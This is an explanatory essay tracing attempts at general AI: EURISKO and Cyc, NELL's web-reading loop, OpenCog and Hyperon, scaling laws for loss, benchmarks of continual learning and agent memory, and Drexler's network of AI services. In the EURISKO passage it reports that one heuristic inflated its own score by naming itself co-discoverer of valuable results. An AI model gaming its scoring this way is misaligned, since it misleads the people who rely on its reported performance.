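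The obvious fix was a program that could write its own heuristics, and Lenat built one, called EURISKO. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament of the space-war game Traveller, where each player designs a fleet on a fixed budget. Most entrants brought about 20 huge ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and it won. It won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat put the credit at 60% for himself and 40% for the program, since every morning he looked over the night's work, deleted bad heuristics and added better ones. (One heuristic had climbed almost to the maximum score by listing itself as a co-discoverer of whatever looked valuable.)

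EURISKO also gradually stopped making progress. Each of its heuristics for writing heuristics was useful only about a dozen times. EURISKO had a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's feedback loop, in which a system's output improves its next round of work, but each round yielded less than the one before.

Lenat decided that people don't run down in this way because their knowledge of the everyday world always lets them find a fresh analogy. A doctor, for example, can think of surrounding an infection as a general would surround an army. But most of Gick and Holyoak's students missed an analogy they had read minutes earlier, which suggests that Lenat overestimated how often people do this. His conclusion still led to his next project.

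### Priming the pump

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd wrote in *CYC* (1985) that large software is limited by the labour it takes and by its brittleness on problems its builders didn't foresee. Lenat often gave the example of a medical program that diagnosed measles from a description of a rusty car with reddish spots. The program had rules about diseases, but no rule that cars don't catch them.

Lenat planned to have people enter common-sense knowledge into Cyc by hand until it knew enough to understand ordinary text, a process he compared to priming a pump. Cyc would then learn by reading, with less and less help, and run its own experiments once it had read everything. He started the project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved it into a company, Cycorp, in 1995.

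*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what the staff entered. Nobody eats while asleep. Other people's noses are normally visible, and their hearts aren't. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Books rarely state such things, because readers must already know them to follow the book.

To find them, the staff looked for places where a writer relies on the reader to fill a gap. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse being led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Everyone understands that the head is the horse's, and that if "head" is changed to "roof", the roof is the barn's. So the system needs to include the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The person entering these facts would then look for the most general version that is still true, perhaps "animals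 have heads", and add that an animal normally has one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it.

An assertion in Cyc is a sentence of formal logic. "People love their children" looks like this:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

That is, for any x and y, if x is a person and x is the parent of y, then x loves y. Lenat and Marcus show how the program uses it on a small question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program assumes the opposite, that the person is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction:

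1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that the daughter walked.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
5. When something makes you happy, you smile.

Line 5 contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes, and the steps explain why. The rules hold only by default (some parents don't love their children), so Cyc collects arguments on both sides of a question and compares them, usually favoring specific rules over general ones. Long chains still need care, because a hundred independent rules that each held 99% of the time would all hold together only 37% of the time.

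### A thousand ways to reason

Reasoning like this is slow when there are millions of rules to choose from. Cyc has a general theorem prover that can in principle work on any question. It also has specialised reasoners that are much faster on the questions they fit. One stores chains of location in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without working through every place in between. Another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

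Cyc's staff noticed that more than a million queries in a row had fallen through to the general prover and timed out. They turned the prover off around 2013. Lenat reported that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

This is probably the best support that any of these projects gives Hanson's picture of intelligence, because the general-purpose part was useless in practice and a large collection of special-purpose parts did the reasoning. But as with the calendar tool, people did the learning. When Cyc was too slow on a new job, Cycorp's staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked them what shortcuts they used, and turned the answer into another reasoner.

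### What the effort bought

| Date | Stage | Size | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | Plan for the first two phases | 30,000 encyclopaedia articles | 150 |
| 1986 | Lenat's estimate for the whole job | 250,000 rules | 350 |
| 1995 | Work done so far | About 1 million assertions | 100 |
| 2023 | Work done so far | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 |

Cyc took nearly six times the labour and 120 times the rules estimated in 1986, and cost about $200 million in total. Researchers who met at Stanford in 1983 to discuss such a project had guessed that it would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. The actual figure was in the middle of that range, so Cyc got roughly the effort that its better-informed backers had expected it to need.

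The number of assertions in Cyc is a poor measure of their value. Instead of writing about a hundred million rules such as "no moose is a mouse", the staff gave Cyc the biologists' classification of living things and added one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other. Lenat called the exact count a red herring. A fairer test is whether the hand-entered knowledge ever enabled Cyc to start learning on its own.

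Learning from text did not take over, and the point at which it was supposed to start kept moving. In the 1995 article, Lenat describes the original plan as writing a million axioms by hand, after which learning from text would take over from the mid-1990s. By the time the team reached a million, he had also spoken of ten million. In 2001 he expected volunteers on the internet to bring the total to 100 million by 2007. In 2015, with 15 million, he judged the preparation for learning from text 95% complete. In 2023, after many millions more assertions had been added, Lenat and Marcus wrote that staff still checked every axiom by hand before it went in.

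The cost of adding an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. Practice and better tools could explain the drop, as could a move towards business rules that a client had already written down. If each piece of knowledge had made the next much easier to add, the cost should have fallen much further.

The obstacle for Cyc was English, because to learn from a newspaper it had to turn the sentences into logic. In a 2006 test, a system for doing this got about half of them right. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc was not as good with language as the chatbots of 2023.

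Cyc did have commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid, a company set up to sell it, which was developing a personal assistant and talking to banks. A Cyc system for the Cleveland Clinic let doctors type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get a list of patients, with the reasons for each choice. Lenat later said that the clinic's system had needed 120,000 new assertions, about half a percent of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions it used in answering were already there. If that's right, the existing knowledge was reusable, which is encouraging for anyone hoping for gradual growth. But the figure is Cycorp's own, and it doesn't show that Cyc did the job better than a simpler database would have.

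### Was Cyc a failure?

*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's conclusion, from a long essay on the project's archives, that Cyc "has failed" and that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting "never came". The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos had already called Cyc a catastrophic failure.

Marcus, who helped Lenat finish his last paper, disagrees. In a tribute written just after Lenat's death in 2023, he calls Cyc "neither a success nor a failure, but somewhere in between", an experiment that "never fully gelled". He notes that the company behind Cyc was still in business after nearly forty years, which very few AI companies manage. He also quotes Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus says Cyc was the first project to show that logic can be scaled up to cover a significant part of common sense.

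Liu and Marcus are mostly answering different questions. Lenat said what Cyc was meant to achieve and by when, and by that standard Liu is plainly right. Cycorp's survival is evidence that it was well managed and had customers who wanted careful databases. Forbus's point is stronger, because an idea can be sound and useful to other researchers even if the system built on it never succeeds, but it isn't a point about general intelligence.

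Outsiders can't tell how much Cyc's common sense contributed. Wolfram calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but never got to try it. Lenat promised him access several times, but it never came, and Lenat eventually admitted he worried that Wolfram would think it was bogus. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a paper sympathetic to this kind of reasoning, says that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, possibly because the system was closed. Marcus himself, writing with Ernest Davis in 2015, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. An open test might have shown that Cyc's common sense was better than its reputation, or that a programmer could have got the same results without it.

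### NELL: reading first

Lenat thought a machine had to know a great deal before it could learn by reading. In January 2010 Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, on the opposite assumption. NELL began with lists of categories (such as cities, fruits and sports teams) and relations (such as which athlete plays for which team), with ten to fifteen examples of each category and relation. It then read web pages around the clock.

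NELL used several extractors to find new facts. One learned phrases that tend to surround members of a category. Given Pittsburgh and Boston as examples of cities, it might learn "mayor of X" and use that phrase to find more cities. Another used lists and tables, since a column containing five known cities probably contains others. A third used spelling and word endings. The program accepted a proposed fact if one extractor gave it very strong support or several gave it weaker support. It then retrained the extractors with the accepted facts as new examples and repeated the process.

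In such a loop, a mistake can become a training example. Mitchell's group tried to limit this by making the categories constrain one another. If nothing can be both a city and a person, for example, evidence that "Lincoln" is a person counts against adding it to the cities.

The group's first report, by Andrew Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues in 2010, covers 67 days of running. They checked samples of the accepted facts by hand:

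| Rounds of the loop | Facts accepted | Estimated share correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

NELL kept adding facts at nearly the same rate, but the quality of the new facts steadily declined, which a chart of the total would not have shown.

Mitchell's favourite example of how this happens is NELL's category for baked goods. NELL filled it sensibly until it accepted "Internet cookies". Because people write about deleting their Internet cookies, NELL began to classify other things that people delete, such as computer files, as baked goods. After about six months without help, roughly a quarter of its categories and relations were doing badly. The researchers then began to spend about five minutes on each category and relation every two weeks, correcting the blatant errors.

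That is very little labour compared with Cyc, where people wrote every rule. By 2018 NELL had collected about 120 million candidate facts, four times Cyc's total, though most had low confidence scores. The project's website put the number held with high confidence at about 2.8 million. NELL's facts were also much simpler than Cyc's assertions. A typical one, "Tea is served with biscuits", doesn't support the kind of reasoning needed to infer a smile from a first step.

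Mitchell's group concluded that a program learns more reliably from its own output when it learns many related tasks together, because each task helps to catch errors in the others. NELL also acquired some abilities beyond the original loop, such as proposing new relations and inferring facts from those it already had. But people had designed the methods for both, and more reading didn't enable it to follow an argument or plan a trip. It became a large, noisy encyclopaedia, far from the general reader Lenat had hoped for.

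### OpenCog: parts that rescue each other

NELL's extractors all did versions of the same job. Ben Goertzel, who founded the open-source project OpenCog in 2008, wanted very different kinds of reasoning to help one another.

The components share a store called the Atomspace. Its entries, called atoms, can represent objects, relations, rules or whole programs. An atom can carry numbers for how likely it is to be true and how much attention it should get at the moment. The original design had one component for reasoning with uncertain logic, one that evolved small programs by trial and selection, and one that shifted attention among the atoms. Each component could read what the others had written to the store.

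Suppose a household robot has to find out why a lamp won't light. The logic component could apply thousands of rules, most of which won't help. The attention component has raised the scores of atoms about bulbs and plugs because they mattered last time, so the logic component tries those first. If no rule fits, the program-evolving component can search records of earlier breakdowns for a pattern and add what it finds to the store as a new rule. Goertzel calls this "cognitive synergy". He argues that every method of this kind gets stuck when the possibilities multiply, but in different places, so one can often help another continue.

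It's a reasonable idea, and it would explain why separate AI techniques had looked so limited, but it makes the project hard to judge. Goertzel has argued that synergy may be slight until nearly all the components are in place and working together, so a half-built system can look unimpressive even if it is on the right track. He may be right, but a half-built system on the wrong track would look unimpressive too. This proposal also differs from the one in which every addition is useful in itself. If most of the benefit comes at the end, somebody has to fund years of work before then.

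Developers used OpenCog to control animals in virtual worlds, to analyse genetic data and to supply some of the conversation of Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. None of these applications came near general intelligence. The team then set out to rewrite the old code instead of continuing to extend it.

The rewrite, Hyperon, has a new Atomspace that can be spread over many computers and a new programming language called MeTTa. Programs in MeTTa are themselves made of atoms, so a program can inspect and change itself or another program. Hyperon is a platform, and someone still has to build a mind on it. Goertzel's design for that mind is PRIMUS, which he developed from CogPrime, OpenCog's earlier blueprint. PRIMUS keeps the idea of cognitive synergy.

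Much of the support comes from SingularityNET, which Goertzel co-founded in 2017 as an online marketplace where AI programs can sell services to people and to one another. It raised about $36 million by selling a digital token. In 2024 it joined two other token-based projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. That year, Goertzel said human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years.

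Those are announcements, and money raised from tokens doesn't measure a system's abilities. The team has also published the code for MeTTa and the new Atomspace, and in 2024 it released an alpha, an early version for developers to try. Outsiders can therefore inspect and run the software, which few could ever do with Cyc. The 2023 paper that set out the Hyperon design is mainly a plan and a rationale. To test the central idea, someone would run the components separately and then together on the same unfamiliar tasks, and see whether the combination solved more than the parts could between them. Neither the design paper nor the alpha release included that comparison.

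Peter Voss, who helped Goertzel and others popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, has pursued a related approach at his company Aigo. Its software stores what it learns in a network of concepts that it can update during a conversation, without retraining. Voss considers this immediate learning essential to AGI and thinks language models lack it. Aigo has sold its technology for customer service, which shows that it is useful there but is little evidence of how far it would go toward general intelligence.

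### Would a learned model have changed the outcome?

A good language model would have removed the obstacle that stopped Cyc. Lenat and Marcus describe asking GPT-3, an early model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logic. The result briefly amazed the team, until they saw that it described the date as touching the object. Even so, they thought it might take less work for Cyc to repair such drafts than to start from English alone. Models have improved enormously since.

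A language model that can read well enough to add knowledge to Cyc may not need Cyc. Wolfram suspects that language models could now generate many of the statements people typed into it, and he takes their success with common sense as a strong hint that common sense never required structured logic. Cyc would still offer a record of its reasoning, with a source for every rule, which matters more to a hospital than to someone asking an everyday question.

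Language models also refute one of Lenat's premises. In 1995 he said that statistics don't resolve questions such as who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Models trained to predict text now routinely answer such questions, without anyone entering the knowledge by hand. Cyc's history is therefore good evidence against entering common sense one rule at a time, but much weaker evidence against building a system piece by piece from parts that can already interpret text.

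NELL's problem is harder to avoid. An agent built on a language model may write a note, find it a month later and treat it as fact. The agent reads far better than NELL did, so it should make fewer mistakes, but a mistake in its notes can spread in the same way, and a person or system outside the agent still has to catch it.

None of these projects was built around a strong general model that other people were improving every few months, and for most of their history no such model existed. Their results therefore can't show whether memory, logic and tools would achieve much more when attached to one. Goertzel's claim about synergy is now easier to test, because a researcher can take one frozen model, add the parts one at a time and then together, and count the tasks it can do each time.

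## Does feeding the system more data make it more general?

Language models learn from the web, as NELL did, but they can also draft contracts, translate and write code. They are trained on far more text than NELL read. Training also changes the weights that the model uses to process all later input, whereas NELL added what it read to a store of facts.

Suppose the company from the earlier example wants its assistant to benefit from 10,000 old contracts. The team could put them in a searchable store and let the assistant look up the relevant ones. It could train the model further on them. Or it could let the assistant work on contracts, keep notes on what went well, and read those notes before the next job.

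*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience, covers all these cases with one formula. At stage n the system has weights θ and stored state s, and an update U uses the latest experience e to change either or both:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

If the model is frozen, only the stored data, s, changes. The model sees that data only as part of its input, so a person could get the same results by pasting the right text into the prompt. Stored data can still add quite a lot, such as a new tax rate for a familiar calculation or instructions for a job the assistant has never done. But if the model can't follow the instructions, adding more of them won't help.

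An agent's notes on its own work have the same limit, and they also depend on what work it has done. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods and found that looking things up worked well when a task needed knowledge. Stored procedures helped agents carry out tasks if the past experience matched the new task's structure. These procedures are therefore least useful for tasks with an unfamiliar structure, which would best show generality.

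Further training is the only option that could make the assistant better at tasks unrelated to contracts, such as following a long argument, but it could also make the assistant worse at some of them.

### What doubling the data buys

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. They look at the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. The best-known formula for how loss falls, as *Fast and Simplex* (2025) sets it out, is:

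L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as powers of N and D respectively.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models. They concluded that a developer with a fixed training budget should use about 20 tokens per weight, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Their constants are now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports a data exponent β of 0.366, compared with the original 0.285. Doubling the data cuts the data term by 22% with the new exponent and by 18% with the old one.

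A deeper problem is that the formula adds the two penalties separately, as if extra data helped a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula is inaccurate mostly when a model has far too much or far too little data for its size. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, so that how much extra data helps depends on the model's size. This cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.17% to 0.70% on their own training runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on another group's. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) proposes replacing the 2022 formula with a curve fitted by a neural network, because the formula has no theoretical basis and fits rather poorly.

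Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted a version that combines the penalties in a similar way:

L = 0.5 + [(1.75/n^0.112)^3.75 + (1.40/d^0.126)^3.75]^(1/3.75)

Here n is the number of weights in hundreds of millions (leaving out those that convert words to and from numbers), and d is the number of tokens in tens of billions. The power of 3.75 makes the larger penalty dominate, so whichever is scarcer, size or data, limits the model. The team fitted the law to models of up to 271 million weights, and it then predicted the losses of a 778-million-weight model to within 0.3%. The constants apply to one model design and one collection of text, so another laboratory would have to fit its own. (The 0.5 is also just the lowest floor the fitting procedure allowed, which makes it a poor estimate of how unpredictable text is.)

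For the 271-million-weight model, the formula gives a loss of 2.32 at 50 tokens per weight. Three successive doublings of the data lower the loss by 0.052, 0.040 and 0.031. Unlimited data would lower it only to 2.11, and going lower would take a larger model.

Huang and colleagues also trained the 778-million-weight model on 100 tokens per weight instead of 50, and its loss fell from 2.0878 to 2.0448. The typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the right next token rose from 12.4% to 12.9%. That gain is small for twice the text but reliable, and developers have kept adding data for such gains well past the 2022 ratio. Among the 257 published models that Huang and colleagues checked, the median ordinary model with 1 to 10 billion weights had trained on 1,040 tokens per weight. This doesn't conflict with Hoffmann's result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens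 per weight is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer may also care about the cost of running the model for years, which favours a smaller model with more training.

### Why better prediction may not mean wider ability

A model can lower its loss without learning to do anything new. On a page of an accounting textbook that includes "4,817 × 36 = 173,412", only the last few tokens test multiplication, so a model can improve its average over the page by learning more company names and stock phrases. Developers usually measure loss on text of the same kind as the training text. Huang and colleagues, for example, took their test documents from the same mixture of sources as their training documents. This is the right way to compare two models, but it doesn't show how either would do on an unfamiliar kind of work.

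Loss is still a fairly good guide to ability on standard tests. Huang and colleagues compared two model designs at 71 combinations of size, data and computing budget. In 59 of them, the design with the lower loss also did better on a suite of 109 tasks. In the other 12, the design with the lower loss did worse on the tasks, though many of the differences were tiny.

It can also go the other way, with a small improvement in loss bringing a large change in what a model can do. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. According to *Emergence* (2025), they called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On such a task, models do no better than chance up to a certain size, then much better. (Krakauer and colleagues' sense of the word is stricter.)

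In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the jump may come from how answers are scored. Suppose a model has to solve a sum whose answer has five digits. As with the ten-step court filing, one mistake spoils the whole answer. If only fully correct answers count, the score stays near zero and then leaps, even though the share of correct digits climbs steadily.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by loss rather than size. They found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until loss falls to a certain level, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". Another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is that the models get better at learning from examples in the prompt. The apparent new abilities would then be one general ability showing up in many tests.

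These accounts could each be right about different tasks. The scoring objection is strongest when applied to forecasting, because a researcher who scores each digit can see the improvement coming. The jump in usefulness is still real, because an accountant can't do much with a total that has only four of its five digits right. If Du and colleagues are right, some gains are also hard to predict, and a team could double its data several times with no visible effect on a task before the next doubling improved performance. Their result also suggests that it matters little whether a model reaches a given loss by being larger or by training on more data.

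### Learning after release

A general intelligence should be able to learn without waiting for a laboratory to retrain it. Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience without losing existing knowledge. Most deployed models don't learn this way through their weights. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that providers update the weights centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

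One reason is catastrophic forgetting. All of a model's skills share the same weights, so training on contracts alone can overwrite what made it good at medical questions. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a service for updating weights from feedback during use, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training or by changing only a small set of added weights. These methods mostly protect old skills, but a more general system would also need forward transfer, in which learning one task makes later ones easier.

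In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues described a language model that adjusts its own weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to cite this work as a turning point. The researchers gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and larger models did this better. But repairing damage restores an ability that training had already produced. A model that used the method to learn an unfamiliar task while keeping its old skills would be much stronger evidence.

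Most tests of continual learning therefore keep the model's weights fixed and test its memory. Of these, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) best separates learning from existing skill. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

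The researchers run each system twice, once with its memory of earlier questions and once starting afresh on every question. They then calculate:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in its input, gained 25.4% on average from memory. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves, so one that scores 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it gains 0.15/0.60, or 25%. With a notepad it maintained itself, the same model gained 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate memory system running on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% and cost the most. On medical cohort studies, the best system learned almost nothing. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Even a perfect score would show only that an agent can learn to handle one particular database or opponent, which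 is useful but falls well short of becoming able to do new kinds of work.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, trace the worse performance of written notes, compared with old transcripts, to rewriting. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory. They then had it go through the same puzzles with the correct solutions, updating a set of written lessons after each one. With those lessons, the model solved only about 54% of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the solutions themselves weren't the problem.

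The model sometimes grouped puzzles that only looked alike, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Each rewrite started from the previous one, so the mistakes built up. Agents with full control over their own memory showed a similar pattern over 400 steps:

| Model | Score without memory | Best score with memory | Score at step 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
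| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it had without memory, so the harm isn't inevitable. But all four ended well below their best. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and summarising them only occasionally. They accept that this can't work in the long run, because the records grow without limit and somebody eventually has to extract general lessons from them.

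Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, tried separating the lessons. Their agent repaired code from several families of problems over 12 rounds. When it could look up only lessons from the current family, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a further 27 runs, separate memories beat a shared memory by 0.063 and no memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than none. Separation works here by stopping one family's lessons from hurting performance on another, but it also prevents the useful transfer between families that a system needs to become more general.

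The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* come closest to ordinary work. Professionals based the 120 tasks on their own jobs, and each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, an agent works out which bug fixes a chip needs, then diagnoses a fault, adapts the fixes, checks the security and writes to customers. An agent has to satisfy every item on a level's checklist to reach the next level.

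The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels when it was allowed one revision after feedback. This score may understate how well it learned, because levels the agent never reached count as failures. It passed the first level in 103 tasks, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. Once it had reached a level, it passed between 66% and 85% of the time, with no steady decline, though the tasks in which it got that far may have been easier. The test had no comparison run in which the agent lost its memory between tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the score came from learning and how much from Opus 5's existing ability.

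### When the text runs out

Huang and colleagues write that the supply of high-quality text, rather than computing power, now limits the first and largest stage of training. Web text as a whole is growing much more slowly than the computing power developers use to train on it.

The limited supply of text is less of a constraint than it sounds, because a model can train on the same text more than once. In the doubling experiment, a second pass over the old text lowered the loss to 2.0452, almost the same as with fresh text (2.0448). Under the team's law, the value of each pass decays exponentially. At 100 tokens per weight, a second pass is worth about 93% of the first, and a tenth would be worth about 54%, though the team tested only up to four passes. Better designs also reduce the amount of text needed. Feeding the model's internal state at one token into its input for the next let a model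 of a given size reach the same loss with up to 47% less text.

Tokens also differ in value. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) stresses that two collections with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in repetition, noise and relevance. A million more routine leases would add many tokens to the company's contract collection, but the model would learn very little from them.

Developers can also have AI write the training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests measuring such text by its effective information rather than its length. If a model paraphrases one contract ten times, the variety may help another model learn what the contract contains, but the copies add no new facts about contract law. Generated text can add more when something outside the model can check it. Suppose a model attempts a proof 100 times and a proof checker accepts three attempts. Those three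 are worth training on because they show how to do something the model usually fails at. No such checker exists for whether a contract clause is wise. Without one, errors can lead to more errors, as they did in NELL.

AI-generated data is likely to help most with mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. For other work, developers need people's judgement or records of real work, which is one reason companies value data from their users.

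### Generality bought task by task

The machine-learning researcher and teacher Andrew Ng thinks most progress already happens this way. He says in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that training on the public web made models far more general than earlier AI, but that "progress got harder" after developers had used nearly all of it. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers now collect or generate data for that subject, clean it and rephrase it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments, often called RL gyms, where it practises a narrow set of tasks. People have read and practised far less than these models, yet they generalise much more widely.

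On this account, a purpose-made dataset is much like one of Hanson's modules, since each is a separate piece of work that adds a particular skill. But all the datasets train the same weights, so training on one might improve performance on other tasks. If it usually does, each new skill should need less data than the last. Otherwise, the system is like Chollet's inefficient learner, whose skills grow only as fast as people can supply examples.

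The results from 2026 fit Ng's description fairly well, though his examples are dated. He wrote that models struggled to use simple websites reliably, but Astra now does fairly well on a hard test of computer use. He expected laboratories to fix such gaps with enough purpose-made practice, so this progress is consistent with his view. Astra's unevenness also seems to fit his description. It did far better on FrontierMath, where computers can mark practice answers, than on AutomationBench, which tests office procedure, although few people would find office procedure harder than research mathematics.

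The results in *Continual Learning Exam* are harder to explain under a strong version of his view. Opus 5 passed the opening level of 95 of the 120 tasks on its first attempt, without feedback. The tasks come from 89 professional roles, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic had built a gym for each of them. But it may have trained the model on plenty of similar professional work, and outsiders can't see the training data. A laboratory could investigate by leaving one occupation out of its purpose-made data, training on all the others, and measuring how much the model improved at the omitted one.

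## Can a network of specialised services match one trained model?

If developers have to supply many skills one at a time, they could leave each skill in a separate system and connect the systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could become general in this way. He called the idea Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

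Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the report in a LessWrong post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes a service as an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, may need to know a lot about law and engineering, but it uses that knowledge only to translate and stops when the translation is finished.

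Drexler's network becomes general without any single service being general, because some of its services make new ones. When a request comes in that nothing in the network can handle, these services train a new system or combine old ones. Kilov's archipelago of experts doesn't include systems that build new experts.

Drexler expects the services that build new services to be specialised too. One might choose a design for the new network and another might pick the training method. This division matters because a single system that could make a service for any task would sound like an AGI already. Most of the disagreement between Drexler and his critics is about whether every kind of task can be divided up like this.

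### One drug trial, many services

Drexler discusses biomedical research as a case study because it involves so many different activities, from modelling cells to dividing up budgets. Suppose a hospital wants to find out whether an existing blood-pressure drug also slows kidney disease. In a network like his, the request might go as follows:

1. A service that interprets requests asks the doctors which patients they mean and what would count as success. They decide that a difference of 4 points on a kidney-function score would matter.
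2. A coordinating service divides up the job. One service searches earlier trials and finds that patients' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Another proposes a dose.
3. A statistics service calculates how many patients the trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs 15.68 × 10² / 4² = 98 in each group.
4. Some patients will drop out, and no service can predict how many. The service-builders find a predictor made for diabetes trials, retrain it on kidney patients' records, test it and add it to the network. It predicts 20%, so the hospital must recruit 98 / 0.8, or about 123 patients per group.
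5. A drafting service writes the plan, a second looks for mistakes, and a third predicts what an ethics committee will object to. The doctors then decide whether to go ahead.

The network has gained a drop-out predictor, which will make the next kidney trial easier to design. The hospital didn't need a single system that could design a whole trial.

The coordinating service may have to choose among millions of others. Drexler suggests giving each task and each service a vector, a list of numbers, so that a task and a suitable service get similar lists. If every vector has length 1, multiplying two of them entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated pair. A task at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a service at (0.6, 0.8), but 0 against one at (−0.6, 0.8). Real vectors have far more entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The retailer Alibaba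 was already using such vectors to recommend products on a scale of billions. If even the best score is low, the network lacks a suitable service, and the request goes to the service-builders.

### A patchwork that nobody designs

In Drexler's network, developers decide what each service is for. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a version that could arise without anyone planning it. Under its "patchwork AGI hypothesis", general ability might first appear in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI, because they have complementary skills and pass work to one another.

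In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One searches for market news and company filings, a second extracts the revenue and income figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trend. The fourth, the orchestrator, assigns the work and combines the results.

A network of agents can add up to general intelligence only if the agents' skills differ. Tomašev and colleagues expect that to happen partly by accident, because a scaffold built for one field often makes an agent worse at others. The agents also need to find and understand each other. Two published standards help with this. The Model Context Protocol gives models a common way to connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents from different makers exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as the individual agents' skills.

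The other main condition is low transaction costs, meaning the cost of finding, connecting and checking an agent on top of the price of its work. Suppose a specialist does a job for 50 cents and a general model does it for $1.50. If using the specialist adds $2 of overhead, nobody will bother. If the overhead falls to 10 cents, the specialist is much cheaper, and other specialists become worth offering. Tomašev and colleagues expect a sparse network while these costs are high, and perhaps a very rapid spread if they fall close to zero. They also warn that companies may need years to reorganise first, as they did with electricity. (What coordination costs do to the size of firms is a separate question in economics.)

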